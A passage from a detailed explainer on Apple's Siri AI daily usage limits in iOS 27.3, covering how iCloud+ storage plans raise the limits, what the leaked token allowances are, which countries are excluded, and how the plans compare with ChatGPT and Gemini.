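| Has no iCloud+ plan | Subscribes to a plan that qualifies | Subscribes to iCloud+, then buys the add-on |
| Has a small plan that doesn't qualify | Moves to a larger plan | Keeps the plan and buys the add-on |
| Already has a large plan for photos | Pays nothing more | Pays for the add-on as well |
| Has the largest plan and still reaches the limit | Has to wait for the limit to reset | May be able to buy more |

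An add-on would have had a commercial advantage for Apple, because if larger plans include higher limits, a heavy user who already has 2TB of storage costs Apple more in server time but brings in no new revenue. Apple earns more only from people who subscribe or upgrade because of the limits, which may be why Cook wanted to see how many would. On the same call, finance chief Kevan Parekh said Apple had passed 1.5 billion paid subscriptions, but he didn't say how many were for iCloud+, so outsiders couldn't estimate how many people would get the higher limits without paying more.

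Cook's wording gave Lovejoy some support. He said Apple "will have" upgrade possibilities, which sounds odd if he meant plans that Apple had sold for years. But nobody outside the test programme had iOS 27 in July, so the future tense could also refer to a higher limit on an existing plan.

Even in July, Gurman's reading was the better one. Lovejoy based his argument on the answer to Ng and did not discuss the answer to Mohan, in which Cook talked about moving up "on an iCloud plan", a phrase that fits a larger plan much better than an add-on. The June notice also supported Gurman's reading, since Apple had promised increased access with most plans and had not mentioned a further purchase. Apple also already required a plan of at least 2TB for its new AI features for home security cameras, such as written descriptions of the footage.

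### The August beta and the September support page

Apple made several more statements before it announced the details. The table shows how the wording changed.

| Date | Where | What the limits cover | How to get more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Notice with the announcement | Some server features, including image generation | Most iCloud+ plans |
| 30 July | Cook on the earnings call | Heavy use of Siri AI | Upgrades on iCloud+ |
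| 9 September | Support page | Siri AI, photo editing, Image Playground, server models in Shortcuts, other companies' apps | "For a fee" |
| 2 November | Ternus on the earnings call | Siri AI, photo editing and "some other things" | Buy "expanded access" |

Apple released the fifth developer beta of iOS 27 on 10 August, between Cook's call and the support page (MacRumors, *Apple Seeds Fifth iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 Betas to Developers*, 2026). A 9to5Mac headline, collected in PULSE's *iOS 27 beta 5 adds option to upgrade iCloud+ subscription* (2026), described an option to upgrade an iCloud+ subscription "for more AI". This fits Gurman's reading better than Lovejoy's, but it is weak evidence about Siri AI because other headlines in the same collection concerned the Home app's camera features, and the option may have been mainly for those.

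Apple first explicitly included the assistant on the September page. MacRumors reported it on 9 September, five days before iOS 27 came out. Techlicious had guessed correctly about images, but Apple did not list video generation.

Apple also changed how it described the payment. In June it had promised more access with most iCloud+ plans. In September it wrote that increased access "will be available for a fee" and did not name iCloud+ in that sentence. Someone who read only the September page could reasonably conclude that Lovejoy had been right. MacRumors reminded its readers of the June promise, and iClarified's *Apple Confirms Siri AI Will Have Daily Usage Limits* (2026) noted that Apple had not explained how it would charge the fee or how access would differ between plans.

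On the same page, Apple was much more precise about cameras. A 2TB plan covers the AI features for one camera, a 6TB plan for two and a 12TB plan for five. By September, Apple therefore had an AI allowance that grew with the storage plan, although it had not said that Siri AI would work the same way.

It was also unclear whether limits were already in force. On the September page, Apple wrote that it would introduce them "in the future". But on another support page, about how to get the new features, it wrote that the same kinds of features "are subject to daily usage limits" and described only the paid option as a future addition. The June notice had also used the present tense, months before the release. Apple may have wanted the right to restrict use from the first day without yet setting a fixed daily allowance. Its separate usage terms would have allowed something similar, since they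 let Apple slow down or suspend "unreasonable" use, which includes automated use.

On its September page, Apple said the limits were meant to keep the service reliable for everyone, whereas Ng and Cook had discussed paid upgrades in connection with costs. Capping heavy use helps with both reliability and costs, but only cost explains why Apple would charge for more access instead of limiting everyone equally.

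### What John Ternus said in November

The remarks by Ternus that the press reported on 3 November came from the previous day's earnings call, his first as chief executive. Apple (2026) had just reported revenue of $114.5 billion, a record for a September quarter, and in the written announcement Ternus promoted Siri AI as part of the company's holiday range.

On the call, Cook said Apple would limit usage of features that rely on server models, including Siri AI and photo editing. He said anyone who needed more "will be able to purchase expanded access in the future". *Apple Plans Paid Expanded Access for Heavier Siri AI Cloud Use* (Quintet, 2026) reported that Ternus connected this option with iCloud+. Ternus said the early iCloud+ plans had been "largely about storage" and that Apple had been adding other features since.

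Almost none of this was new. "Expanded access", "in the future" and "server-side models" had all appeared on Apple's support pages. But on 3 November, nearly eight weeks after the September page, TechRadar's *Apple's new Siri AI isn't going to be unlimited* described the limits as something Apple had "just confirmed". The same thing had happened in the summer, when a remark on an earnings call drew attention to a plan that Apple had already published in small print.

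Apple had promised more access with iCloud+ in June and more access for a fee in September. Ternus now discussed the purchase and the subscription together, which made it more likely that the fee was simply the price of an iCloud+ plan. This did not settle the matter, and Quintet noted that Apple had not said whether customers would get a meter on every iCloud+ plan, a top-up pack (Lovejoy's add-on) or a new plan.

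Snell was more confident after the same call, and took it as settled that Apple was using iCloud+ status to decide who gets more daily use of its server-based AI features. He described iCloud+ as slowly turning from a storage plan into a broader membership, which in 100 countries now includes the Apple TV streaming service and the games service Apple Arcade. He also saw a commercial motive, because Services revenue had grown by almost 10 percent, its slowest rate in three years, and he thought analysts would be glad to hear that AI might help it grow. Rijo more cautiously reported a plan to let people who use up their daily allowance pay for more.

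### How the November plan settled the question

Two weeks after Ternus spoke, the daily limits appeared in the second beta of iOS 27.3, with higher limits on most iCloud+ plans. This matched Gurman's reading of Cook. Customers with a qualifying plan get the higher limit without buying an AI add-on. Those without one can move to a larger plan, which is the most natural meaning of "buy up the stack".

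Lovejoy's worry about existing subscribers came true in one country, the UK, though not in the way he expected. Customers there can pay for a large plan and still get only the free allowance. In July, Cook had not mentioned differences between countries.

Cook's admission that Apple had no complete plan also looks more candid in hindsight than Lovejoy thought. Apple didn't publish the details until three and a half months later, two months after Siri AI became available to the public.

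## How the daily limits and iCloud+ plans work

From iOS 27.3, each device gets a free daily allowance for the AI features that run on Apple's servers. iCloud+ plans of 200GB or more increase this allowance, and the largest plan provides up to 20 times the free amount. Apple published this scheme on 16 November 2026 and left plan prices unchanged. It has not published the size of the free allowance, which it calls the standard device limit, so customers can compare the plans but can't tell how many requests any plan allows.

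The scheme takes effect with the public release of iOS 27.3. In *Apple verteilt iOS 27.3 und Co. als Release Candidate*, van Genabith (2026) expected that release in the week after the release candidate. The rules below are as of 16 November, and Apple's usage terms let it change the limits and the features they cover at any time.

Apple uses "the 2027 software releases" to mean iOS 27 and the matching systems for its other devices, even though they came out in September 2026. The limits start with the 27.3 update, regardless of the calendar year.

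### Which features Apple caps

*Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+* (Hackett, 2026), a post on the blog 512 Pixels, reproduces Apple's new list. The list sorts the features from the September notice into four categories: Siri AI, images, workflows and automation (the server models in Shortcuts), and other companies' apps. The images category combines Image Playground with the photo tools, which Apple had listed separately in September. *Apple Intelligence is no longer unlimited* (Khan, 2026) reports that each device has a standard limit for each category. If all the features in a category share that limit, making many pictures in Image Playground could leave someone unable to use Clean Up on a photo later that day, though Siri AI would still work because it has its own limit. Hackett understood Apple to mean a limit for each feature, in which case Clean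 Up would still work too.

Apple also says the capped features "include, but aren't limited to" these categories, so it can cap others without rewriting the scheme.

### Which Siri requests stay free

When a user reaches the Siri AI limit, requests that Apple classes as advanced stop working for the rest of the day. Everyday requests, such as setting timers and alarms or creating calendar events, always work.

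A text message can count as an everyday or an advanced request, depending on how much work Siri has to do before sending it. Viticci's *Apple Details Siri AI Daily Usage Limits for 2027* quotes two examples from Apple. Texting a friend that a party is at a certain address is an everyday request, because the user supplies the whole message. Asking Siri to text the friend the party's address and the time they need to leave home is an advanced request, because Siri has to find the address, look up when the party starts, estimate the journey time and work out when to leave.

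Apple's other example of an advanced request is adding a summary of a travel note to an email draft. By that standard, the earlier request to find a hotel confirmation number and send it to a friend is clearly advanced. Questions that Siri AI answers from the web are harder to classify because Apple gives no example of one. They probably also count as advanced, since Siri AI has to read several pages and compose an answer.

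### What happens at the limit

Apple notifies users when they reach the daily limit. They can then wait for it to reset or move to a larger iCloud+ plan. IT之家's *苹果iOS 27.3测试版新增Siri AI每日限额，付费订阅iCloud+可提升2~20倍* (2026) reports that users also get a warning as they approach the limit.

For the rest of the day, Siri behaves much as it did before iOS 27. Velasco (2026), in *Your iPhone Gets a Daily Siri AI Cap Unless You Pay*, calls this a significant downgrade for people used to conversing with it. That seems fair, although the downgrade lasts only until midnight. The other categories may have no simpler version to fall back on. Under Apple's usage terms, a feature that reaches its limit may become unavailable altogether, while the user's other features keep working.

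The limits reset at around midnight in the user's time zone. In September, Apple had promised only that a feature would return after a "time out period", so this rule is clearer than the old one. Khan lists three special cases:

- For travellers, the reset follows the time zone of their Apple Account's region. A visitor to London with a Japanese account would get a new allowance at three in the afternoon in winter, when it is midnight in Tokyo.
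- In a Family Sharing group, which lets relatives share Apple subscriptions, it follows the time zone of the person who bought the plan. If a parent in New York pays, a daughter in Los Angeles gets her new allowance at nine in the evening.
- For people who aren't signed in to an Apple Account, the limit resets after about 24 hours.

Unused allowance does not carry over to the next day, which is hard on people whose use is uneven. Someone who uses exactly the standard limit every day uses 30 days' worth of allowance a month. Someone who needs five times the limit on each of four Saturdays, and nothing on other days, uses only 20 days' worth but still hits the cap four times, and would need the 2TB plan to avoid it. The rule has some technical justification, because Apple can't save idle processor time from one day to use on another.

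### The free allowance and the shared extra

The free allowance is per device rather than per Apple Account, so someone with an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac has three allowances, each usable only on its own device. The extra allowance from iCloud+ belongs to the plan. Each device uses up its free allowance before drawing on the plan's extra allowance, according to Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026). A family member who makes only a few requests therefore leaves the whole extra allowance for the others.

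IT之家 reports that family members share the extra usage on a first-come, first-served basis, so a teenager who generates images before school could use it all up. If Apple keeps the shared usage separate for each category, as it does with the free limits, a parent could still use the extra usage for Siri AI.

Sharing also makes the multiples less generous than they look. Suppose the 200GB plan, which Apple advertises as up to twice the standard device limit, adds one standard limit a day for the whole family. Only someone with one device and no family group would get the full doubling. A single person with three devices would go from three limits to four, and a family of four with one phone each would go from four free limits to five, an increase of 25 percent. The 2TB plan would give that family eight limits, double what it has without a plan, and the 12TB plan would give it 23, nearly six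 times as many.

### What each plan adds

The table combines the US prices with the multiples that Apple published in November. The numbers of cameras come from Apple's September support page, and Apple reserves the right to change them.

| Plan | Price per month | Daily limit | Price per added limit | AFM Cloud Pro in Shortcuts | Home cameras with AI features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | Free | Standard | – | No | None |
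| 50GB | $0.99 | Standard | – | No | None |
| 200GB | $2.99 | Up to 2× | $2.99 | Yes | None |
| 2TB | $9.99 | Up to 5× | $2.50 | Up to 5× the access | 1 |
| 6TB | $29.99 | Up to 10× | $3.33 | Up to 10× the access | 2 |
| 12TB | $59.99 | Up to 20× | $3.16 | Up to 20× the access | 5 |

The price per added limit treats the whole subscription as a payment for AI:

price per added limit = monthly price ÷ (multiple − 1)

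The formula subtracts one on the assumption that the multiple includes the free allowance. With the 2TB plan, a customer pays $9.99 for four standard limits a day on top of the free one, or $2.50 each. Apple's table supports this reading, as the same row lists "Standard Device Limit" for people without a plan and "Up to 2× Standard Device Limit" for the 200GB plan. IT之家 also describes the plans as raising the limit to a multiple of the free amount, not as adding that multiple to it. If the multiples came on top of the free allowance, the prices per limit would be $1.50, $2.00, $3.00 and $3.00, and the 200GB plan would be the cheapest.

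From 2TB upwards, Apple charges about $5 a month per terabyte of storage, with no volume discount. The 6TB plan has three times the storage of the 2TB plan at three times the price, but only twice the AI limit. Upgrading from 200GB to 2TB costs an extra $7 a month and adds three standard limits, at $2.33 each. Going from 2TB to 6TB costs another $20 a month and adds five, at $4.00 each, making it the worst-value upgrade for AI use. Going from 6TB to 12TB adds ten, at $3.00 each.

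All these figures are for a customer who uses the full extra allowance every day. A 200GB subscriber who exceeds the free limit on only four days a month pays about 75 cents per day of extra use, compared with 10 cents for one who exceeds it every day.

IT之家, citing MacRumors, reports that Apple offers no AI allowance larger than the 12TB plan's. Customers who use it up have to wait until midnight.

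### New buyers and existing subscribers

Most of the cost falls on people who don't yet have enough storage to qualify for the higher limits. MacRumors reported that these limits come at no additional cost in most countries, so anyone there who already pays for 200GB or more pays nothing extra. The next table shows how much more a US customer would pay each month to reach a given multiple.

| Current plan | Up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× | Up to 20× |
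|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.99 | $9.99 | $29.99 | $59.99 |
| 50GB | $2.00 | $9.00 | $29.00 | $59.00 |
| 200GB | $0 | $7.00 | $27.00 | $57.00 |
| 2TB | $0 | $0 | $20.00 | $50.00 |
| 6TB | $0 | $0 | $0 | $30.00 |
| 12TB | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Two people who use Siri AI equally can therefore pay different amounts for it. Someone who already fills a 2TB plan with family videos gets up to five times the standard limit at no extra charge. Someone who keeps 40GB of photos in the 50GB plan has to pay $9 a month more for the same limit, and will leave nearly 2TB of storage empty. Apple has not announced a plan sold only for Siri AI, according to Gizchina.

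The main objection to the bundle is that people who want a larger AI allowance must also pay for storage they may not need. This objection is weak for the 200GB plan, because an extra $2 or $3 a month is not much for a larger allowance, even if the buyer has no use for the storage. Empty storage also costs Apple very little, so a separate AI plan would not necessarily be much cheaper. The objection is stronger for the larger plans. A heavy user who wants ten times the limit has to pay $29.99, and Apple offers no way to find out whether a smaller increase, such as seven times, would cost less.

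Bundling the AI allowance with storage also makes the plan harder to cancel. A customer who subscribes for the allowance may gradually fill the storage with photos, and would then have to move or delete them first.

Apple still gives reliability as its reason for the limits. tbreak's *Siri AI May Tell Power Users*, written before Apple published the scheme, accepted the engineering reasons for them but added that they gave Apple a neat way to sell larger plans. Velasco wrote more harshly that Apple was looking to "cash in". That criticism fits new buyers better than existing subscribers, who pay Apple nothing extra.

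Others doubt that the product is worth paying for. Viticci found it a little funny that people have to worry about limits on models he considers quite bad compared with the best available. Gizchina pointed to early reviews of the HomeView, Apple's new home display, in which Siri AI failed at some basic tasks, and called a paid upgrade "a hard sell". Poor answers matter more under a daily limit because repeating a failed request may use up more of the allowance.

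### Multiples of an unknown number

Apple describes the free Siri AI allowance as "generous" but gives no figure. Hackett asked how large the limits are and answered, "Who knows!" He compared Apple's table to a "Bezos chart", a joke about the charts without numbers that Amazon became known for under Jeff Bezos. AppleInsider's *Siri AI daily usage limits and fees will launch with iOS 27.3* (2026) called the free amount "quite vague", and van Genabith still found the limits opaque when the release candidate came out. The only numbers come from testers and leaks. For example, *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%* (Chawake, 2026) describes a reported fall from 320 requests to 20 per device.

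Without knowing the free limit, a customer can't work out which plan to buy. Someone who makes 50 advanced requests a day would need no plan if the free limit were 60, the 200GB plan if it were 30, and the 2TB plan if it were 10.

Apple has a reasonable explanation for not giving one fixed number. Its limits may vary with the feature, the complexity of the request and the demand on its servers, among other factors. A request that takes four trips to a server costs Apple more than one that takes a single trip, so the same number of requests can involve very different amounts of work. But Apple could publish a typical range or a guaranteed minimum for busy days. It could also state the allowance in its own units and list how many units common tasks use.

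The words "up to" make each multiple a maximum, so a 200GB subscriber could get only 1.5 times the standard limit on some days without Apple breaking its promise. The standard limit can also fall when demand is high. If it dropped by 40 percent on a busy evening, a 2TB subscriber with the full five times would have only three times the normal free amount. Apple may have chosen the wording simply because families and owners of several devices don't get the full multiple anyway, but it has not promised any subscriber a minimum.

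Apple also sets both the free limit and the terms of the paid plans. If it lowered the free limit, more people would have a reason to subscribe, and existing subscribers would get less for the same price. Apple could do this without changing any number in its table. Nothing suggests that it plans to, and a very low free limit would annoy the people it wants to persuade to use Siri AI. Still, if Apple published a minimum, users could see such a cut.

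### Shortcuts, cameras and Apple One

For most features, a subscription changes only how much a person can use them, but people without a plan, or with the 50GB plan, can't use AFM Cloud Pro in Shortcuts at all. The September page listed both server models in Shortcuts without this restriction, so someone who has built a shortcut around Cloud Pro may have to pay to keep it working after the update, or switch it to the less capable AFM Cloud.

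The Shortcuts multiples also use a different base. It seems to be the 200GB plan, since Apple promises "access" with that plan and up to five times the access with the 2TB plan. If so, moving from 200GB to 2TB multiplies the Cloud Pro allowance by five, but the Siri AI limit by only two and a half. The restriction makes sense for Apple because automated tasks can run often, but people with elaborate shortcuts can't tell from "access" how many times a day those shortcuts will work.

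The plan also determines how many home security cameras get AI features. According to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Home Features Require 2TB iCloud+ Plan in iOS 27* (2026), the 50GB plan covers ordinary recording from one camera, the 200GB plan from up to five and the 2TB plan from any number. These recordings don't use up the customer's storage. A household with three cameras can record from all of them on the 200GB plan for $2.99 a month, but needs the 12TB plan at $59.99 a month to have AI features such as video summaries on all three.

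It is less certain what Apple One subscribers get. In June, iThinkDifferent's *iOS 27 gives iCloud+ users more Apple Intelligence access* predicted that the higher limits would extend to the bundle, which includes iCloud+ storage, but Apple's November table has no column for Apple One. Bundled storage presumably counts like the same plan bought separately, so a bundle with 50GB would add nothing and one with 2TB would raise the limit by up to five times. This is worth confirming before switching to Apple One for the AI allowance.

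### Countries where iCloud+ does not raise the limits

On 18 November, TecStudio's *Brasil e Reino Unido ficam sem limite extra da Siri AI* (2026) listed four markets that Apple's support document excludes from the extra Siri AI limits: Brazil, the European Union, South Korea and the UK. MacRumors reported only the UK, but TecStudio's list is later and fuller, so it is the better guide. Gizchina mentions that the cheapest plan, 50GB, adds nothing in Canada, but this is true everywhere.

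In the four excluded markets, a subscriber with 12TB gets the same daily limit as someone who pays nothing. Users there who reach the limit can't buy more, so they have to wait for the reset or continue on another device that has its own free allowance.

It is unclear whether the exclusion covers every capped feature. MacRumors says it applies to the server-based features in general, whereas TecStudio refers to increased access to Siri AI. The difference matters most in the EU, where iPhones and iPads have the image tools but not Siri AI. If the exclusion covers only Siri AI, a French iPhone owner with the 2TB plan might still get a higher limit for editing photos. If AFM Cloud Pro counts as increased access, nobody in the excluded markets can use it in Shortcuts, even with the most expensive plan.

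Apple has not explained the exclusions, as TecStudio and AppleInsider's *iCloud+ subscribers get higher Siri AI limits, but not everywhere* (2026) note. 9to5Mac suggested that they may be connected to Apple's disputes with regulators in these places, and TecStudio repeated this as a guess. AppleInsider's *Sunday Reboot* (2026) accused Apple of pettiness towards the UK but conceded that the company's motive was entirely unclear.

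The regulatory theory has some support in the EU, where Apple already blames the Digital Markets Act for the absence of Siri AI from iPhones. But a dispute with the authorities can't explain the choice by itself, because the US government sued Apple in 2024 for allegedly monopolising the smartphone market, and American subscribers still get the higher limits. A concern about bundling would explain it better, since competition regulators sometimes object when a large company uses one popular service to promote another, and Apple is now using its storage plans to promote its AI. Apple may have left the bundle out where it thought a challenge was most likely, out of caution rather than spite, but this is also a guess.

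Apple has not said whether or when it will lift the exclusions, so customers in these markets have no reason yet to choose a larger plan for Siri AI.

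## How many requests the free limit allows

Apple describes the free limit for Siri AI as "generous." According to a leak, the limit in iOS 27.3 is 20 usage tokens per device per day. Siri uses one token each time it contacts Apple's servers. It often has to do this twice to answer a question, so 20 tokens would cover about ten questions. Apple has not confirmed these figures.

### The leaked allowances

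The figures come from a developer known online as pdfu, who dug through the second beta of iOS 27.3 and posted the findings on X on 26 November. Two days later, IT之家's *iOS 27.3前瞻苹果AI限额* (2026) and Gizchina's *Siri AI's 20-Token Daily Limit, Is it too small?* (2026) reported these daily allowances:

| Feature | Tokens per device without a plan | Most that one device can use with the 2TB plan |
|---|---|---|
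| Siri AI | 20 | 100 |
| Image Playground and generative photo editing | 10 | 50 |
| Cloud model in Shortcuts | 5 | 25 |
| Other companies' apps | 5 | 25 |

A device reaches the totals in the last column only if no other device or family member uses the plan's extra tokens. It is unclear whether each outside app gets five tokens or all outside apps share five.

The leak fits the scheme Apple published. Its rows match Apple's four categories, and its 2TB totals are five times the free ones. But Apple published the scheme ten days before pdfu's post, so the match does not confirm the number 20. Nor do the many later articles, which repeat the same leak. *Kuota Siri AI Dikabarkan Anjlok 94 Persen di iOS 27.3* (Jumali, 2026), for example, cites AppleInsider, which got the figures from pdfu. Apple may also have changed the allowances in the third beta or the release candidate.

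### How a device spends its tokens

According to IT之家, the device first contacts Apple's Token Granting Service, which has access to the user's identity and remaining allowance but not to what the user wants to ask. The service sends back one-time tokens, usually five at a time, and the device stores them and uses one for each request to Private Cloud Compute. If pdfu is right, Apple enforces the caps with anonymous credentials, as its 2024 design would allow.

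In pdfu's example, asking Siri to find a nearby bookshop that is open uses two tokens. The free allowance would cover ten such questions a day, and the 2TB plan's 100 tokens would cover 50. Complex tasks use two or three tokens each. If each task uses three, the free allowance covers six a day and the 2TB plan covers 33.

Tokens work only on the device that requested them, which could waste some of a family's shared allowance. Suppose four relatives on the 200GB plan have each used up their own 20 tokens. The plan adds 20 shared tokens, or four batches of five. If each relative then asks one two-token question, each phone fetches a batch and the shared allowance is gone, although 12 of the 20 tokens are unused. This assumes phones don't return unused tokens, and neither report mentions a way to return them.

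In the second beta, each trip to the server uses one token, whether the server processes a single sentence or a long email thread. IT之家 reports that Apple plans to add a refund so that simple requests use fewer tokens, but the refund was not yet active. If it returned one of the two tokens for the bookshop question, the free allowance of 20 tokens would cover nearly twice as many such questions.

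### A day of mixed use

The next table shows a day's use by someone with one iPhone and no plan. Only the token count for the bookshop question comes from pdfu's example. The other Siri AI requests use two or three tokens each, in line with the leak, and each image or email is assumed to use one.

| Activity | Category | Tokens used | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set an alarm and two timers, text a friend | Everyday requests | 0 | – |
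| Ask when to leave for an appointment | Siri AI | 3 | 17 of 20 |
| Find a bookshop that is open | Siri AI | 2 | 15 of 20 |
| Find the Lisbon hotel booking and send the number to a friend | Siri AI | 3 | 12 of 20 |
| Repeat the request because Siri chose the wrong booking | Siri AI | 3 | 9 of 20 |
| Ask three questions that need a web search | Siri AI | 6 | 3 of 20 |
| Remove strangers from three photos | Images | 3 | 7 of 10 |
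| Make four versions of a birthday picture | Images | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Summarise five emails with a shortcut | Shortcuts | 5 | 0 of 5 |

Seven advanced requests use 17 of the 20 Siri AI tokens, which leaves enough for one more. If the hotel request takes four trips, as in the earlier example, the seven requests use 19 tokens, and the one left isn't enough even for another bookshop question. Siri might stop halfway through a task that needs more tokens than the device has left, but the reports don't cover this.

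The user runs out of Shortcuts tokens first, after five emails. If the Shortcuts allowance follows Apple's published multiples, the earlier example shortcut, which summarises 80 emails a day, would need the 12TB plan, because the 6TB plan would provide only 50 tokens and the 12TB plan 100.

For most people, 20 tokens is probably enough. The earlier figures for Siri requests and active devices average about one request a day per device, although this includes devices that can't run Siri AI and people who never use Siri. According to Gizchina, the limit will suit people who mainly use Siri for alarms and music, but is tight for anyone who expected the smarter assistant Apple advertised. Someone who uses Siri AI for the tasks in Apple's demonstrations could reach the limit by the afternoon.

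### The reported cut from 320 to 20

pdfu later reported that iOS 27.2 allowed 320 requests a day per device. A drop to 20 is a 93.75 percent cut, which headline writers rounded to 93 or 94.

The two figures are probably in the same unit. 华商网's *苹果Siri AI免费额度暴跌93%* (2026) gives both in "metering units", which Chawake and iMore's *I’d be mad about this if I used Siri* (2026) call requests. A metering unit is most likely one request, since each token allows one request to a server. The comparison would then be between 160 bookshop questions a day and ten, not 320 and ten.

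The old and new limits may not cover the same features. The new system has a separate budget for each of four categories, totaling 40 tokens a day for a device without a plan. If the 320 covered every server feature, the overall cut would be 87.5 percent. Press accounts describe the 320 as a Siri AI allowance, which supports the higher percentage, but they don't say whether other features had their own budgets in iOS 27.2.

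It is also unclear what paying users had before. AppleInsider's *Siri AI limits are severely cut for iPhone users without iCloud+* (2026) reports that the cut affects users across the board, including those who pay for iCloud+. Apple introduces the higher limits for subscribers only with iOS 27.3, so they presumably had the same 320 per device as everyone else. Jumali gives the number of tokens each plan adds, which makes it possible to estimate the change for one device and for three:

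| Plan | Shared extra tokens | Total for one device | Change from 320 | Total for three devices | Change from 960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or 50GB | 0 | 20 | −94% | 60 | −94% |
| 200GB | 20 | 40 | −88% | 80 | −92% |
| 2TB | 80 | 100 | −69% | 140 | −85% |
| 6TB | 180 | 200 | −38% | 240 | −75% |
| 12TB | 380 | 400 | +25% | 440 | −54% |

On these figures, everyone would lose except 12TB subscribers with a single device, who would gain. Owners of several devices would lose a larger share because the old allowance applied in full to each device. The 2TB plan adds 80 tokens to the free 20, which supports the earlier reading that Apple's multiples, such as "up to 5×", include the free allowance.

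These percentages measure the most a person could use, not actual use. Someone who needs 15 tokens a day loses nothing, while someone who needs 60 loses two thirds of them. Few people can have come near 320. iMore cites one Reddit user who had not known a limit existed and another who doubted that people use Siri often enough to reach the new one.

The old limit looks more like protection against automated abuse than an allowance for ordinary use. At 0.4 cents per trip, the high case in the earlier cost estimate, a device that used 320 tokens every day would cost Apple $467 a year, compared with $29 for one that used 20. The paid allowances are small enough to limit Apple's risk. A 2TB subscriber who used all 80 extra tokens every day would cost Apple $9.60 a month in the high case, slightly less than the plan's $9.99 price, although Apple also has to pay for the storage.

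华商网 wrote that the lower limit was already in force in the US, Japan and Hong Kong by 28 November. That conflicts with Apple's plan to start the limits with the final version of iOS 27.3. The article probably refers to beta testers in those places.

### The general pool in the UK and elsewhere

The separate budgets apply in only 16 regions, according to pdfu. Gizchina names the US, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and Mexico among them. In places such as the UK, devices instead draw tokens in batches from a general pool.

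The size of this pool is unknown. If it covers every feature, as its name suggests, someone in London who makes many pictures in Image Playground could have fewer tokens left for Siri AI. That would not happen in New York. A London user who never makes pictures could use the whole pool for Siri AI.

The six regions that Gizchina names include none of the markets where iCloud+ does not raise the limits. Apple may therefore have set up separate budgets only where it sells higher limits and kept an older system elsewhere. If that older system still provides 320 tokens, British users would have a far larger free allowance than Americans, and it would matter much less that they can't buy more. This is speculation, and Apple could move the UK to the new budgets at any time.

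### What happened when people used it

Mahmoud Itani of Macworld reached the cap after a handful of fairly light tasks, although he had the 2TB plan. Gizchina, which relays his experience, doesn't specify the tasks or the software version. He reached the cap before the public release of iOS 27.3, so he was using either a beta or an earlier version of iOS 27.

His result is hard to reconcile with the leaked allowance. If a handful means five tasks and he had all 100 tokens, each task used 20, about seven times as many as the leak suggests for a complex one. If he had only the free 20 tokens, each task used four, which is much more plausible. Perhaps the beta did not yet apply the plan's extra tokens, or other devices had used them up. He may also have chosen tasks that took many more trips than they appeared to. The result is even harder to explain if he was using iOS 27.2 and its limit really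 was 320.

A developer also reached the limit in the second beta, according to ePrice's *免費用戶有限額！蘋果 iOS 27.3 發現 Siri AI 設「每日使用上限」，7 大進階指令條件曝光*. The developer saw a notice that the day's advanced requests had run out, but some simple commands still worked. This shows that the cap was active in the beta and that Siri fell back to basic commands as Apple had promised, though not how many tokens the developer had.

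The Reddit comments iMore collected are weaker evidence because they are personal accounts, not tests. Several people described slow answers or said they had gone back to the older Siri. One wrote that if Apple was going to meter its AI, it should "at least make your AI actually work". This complaint is relevant to the limit because a wrong answer uses as many tokens as a right one. In the mixed day above, one mistake used 15 percent of the free allowance.

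Anyone with iOS 27.3 can roughly check the leak by repeatedly asking the bookshop question on a device that has no plan and has not used Siri AI that day. If the free allowance is 20 tokens and the question still uses two, Siri AI should answer it ten times before reaching the limit. A much higher count would mean Apple had raised the allowance or introduced the refund. The test uses up the day's allowance.

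### Comparison with ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are the obvious alternatives for someone who runs out of Siri AI requests. The table lists their US plans as of early 2026. Both companies often change their prices and limits, so the table is more useful for comparing the plans than for checking current prices.

| Service | Free | Up to about $10 a month | About $20 a month |
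|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI, from the leak | 20 server trips a day per device | 2TB iCloud+, $9.99: up to 100 server trips a day | No plan at this price |
| ChatGPT, early 2026 | 10 messages with the main model every five hours | Go, $8: about ten times as many messages as the free plan | Plus, $20: 160 messages with the main model every three hours |
| Gemini, early 2026 | Basic access, with limits that could change daily | Google AI Plus, $7.99: higher limits and 200GB of storage | Google AI Pro, $19.99: still higher limits and 2TB of storage |

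The two free limits can't be compared directly because they count different things. ChatGPT counted each message once, even if the model searched several websites before answering, while Apple counts every time Siri AI contacts its servers. Siri AI's free allowance covers about ten simple questions a day, at two tokens each. ChatGPT's free plan allowed ten messages every five hours, so someone who spread their questions over 15 waking hours could send 30. Once users reached the limit, ChatGPT continued the conversation with a smaller model, whereas Siri goes back to basic commands.

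The number of messages is also a poor measure of what the user gets. Siri AI can search the phone's messages and act in its apps, which a request such as the Lisbon booking needs. A chatbot was usually the better choice for a long conversation about a subject, an essay or a piece of code, and its limit was easier to understand.

Google also bundled AI with storage, but charged more for the combination. In early 2026, it sold 2TB of storage without the better AI plan for $9.99 a month, the same price as Apple's 2TB plan. Adding the better AI plan cost another $10 a month, or $5 with 200GB of storage. Apple charges nothing extra for the AI allowance at either storage size. Apple's bundle was cheaper for someone who needed the storage anyway, though the buyer got more use of a phone assistant rather than a general chatbot. ChatGPT's plans didn't include comparable storage, so they suited people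 who wanted only the AI.

### Whether a 12GB device uses fewer tokens

iMore quotes a Reddit user who asked why there are limits at all when requests can run on the device. Requests that stay on the device should not use any of the free allowance, so a 12GB device would use fewer tokens if its larger on-device model made fewer calls to the server. If it made one fewer call for the bookshop question, the free allowance would cover 20 such questions instead of ten.

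There is no good evidence of such a saving for Siri AI itself, since neither the expressive voices nor the improved dictation replaces a request to a server. IT之家 and Gizchina don't say which device pdfu used for the bookshop question, so how much of the limit it used can't show a difference between devices either. To measure a difference, a tester would have to ask the same questions on an iPhone 17 and an iPhone 17 Pro, with the same software and no paid plan, and count how many each answers before reaching the limit.

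The larger on-device model is more likely to save server requests in other companies' apps. In the developer's forum test, the smaller model, which runs on the iPhone 16, failed 20 of the 50 tasks, and the larger one, which runs on the iPhone 17 Pro Max, failed one. If the app sent each failed task to a server at one token each, the iPhone 16 would use 20 tokens, four times the free daily allowance for outside apps, and the iPhone 17 Pro Max would use one.
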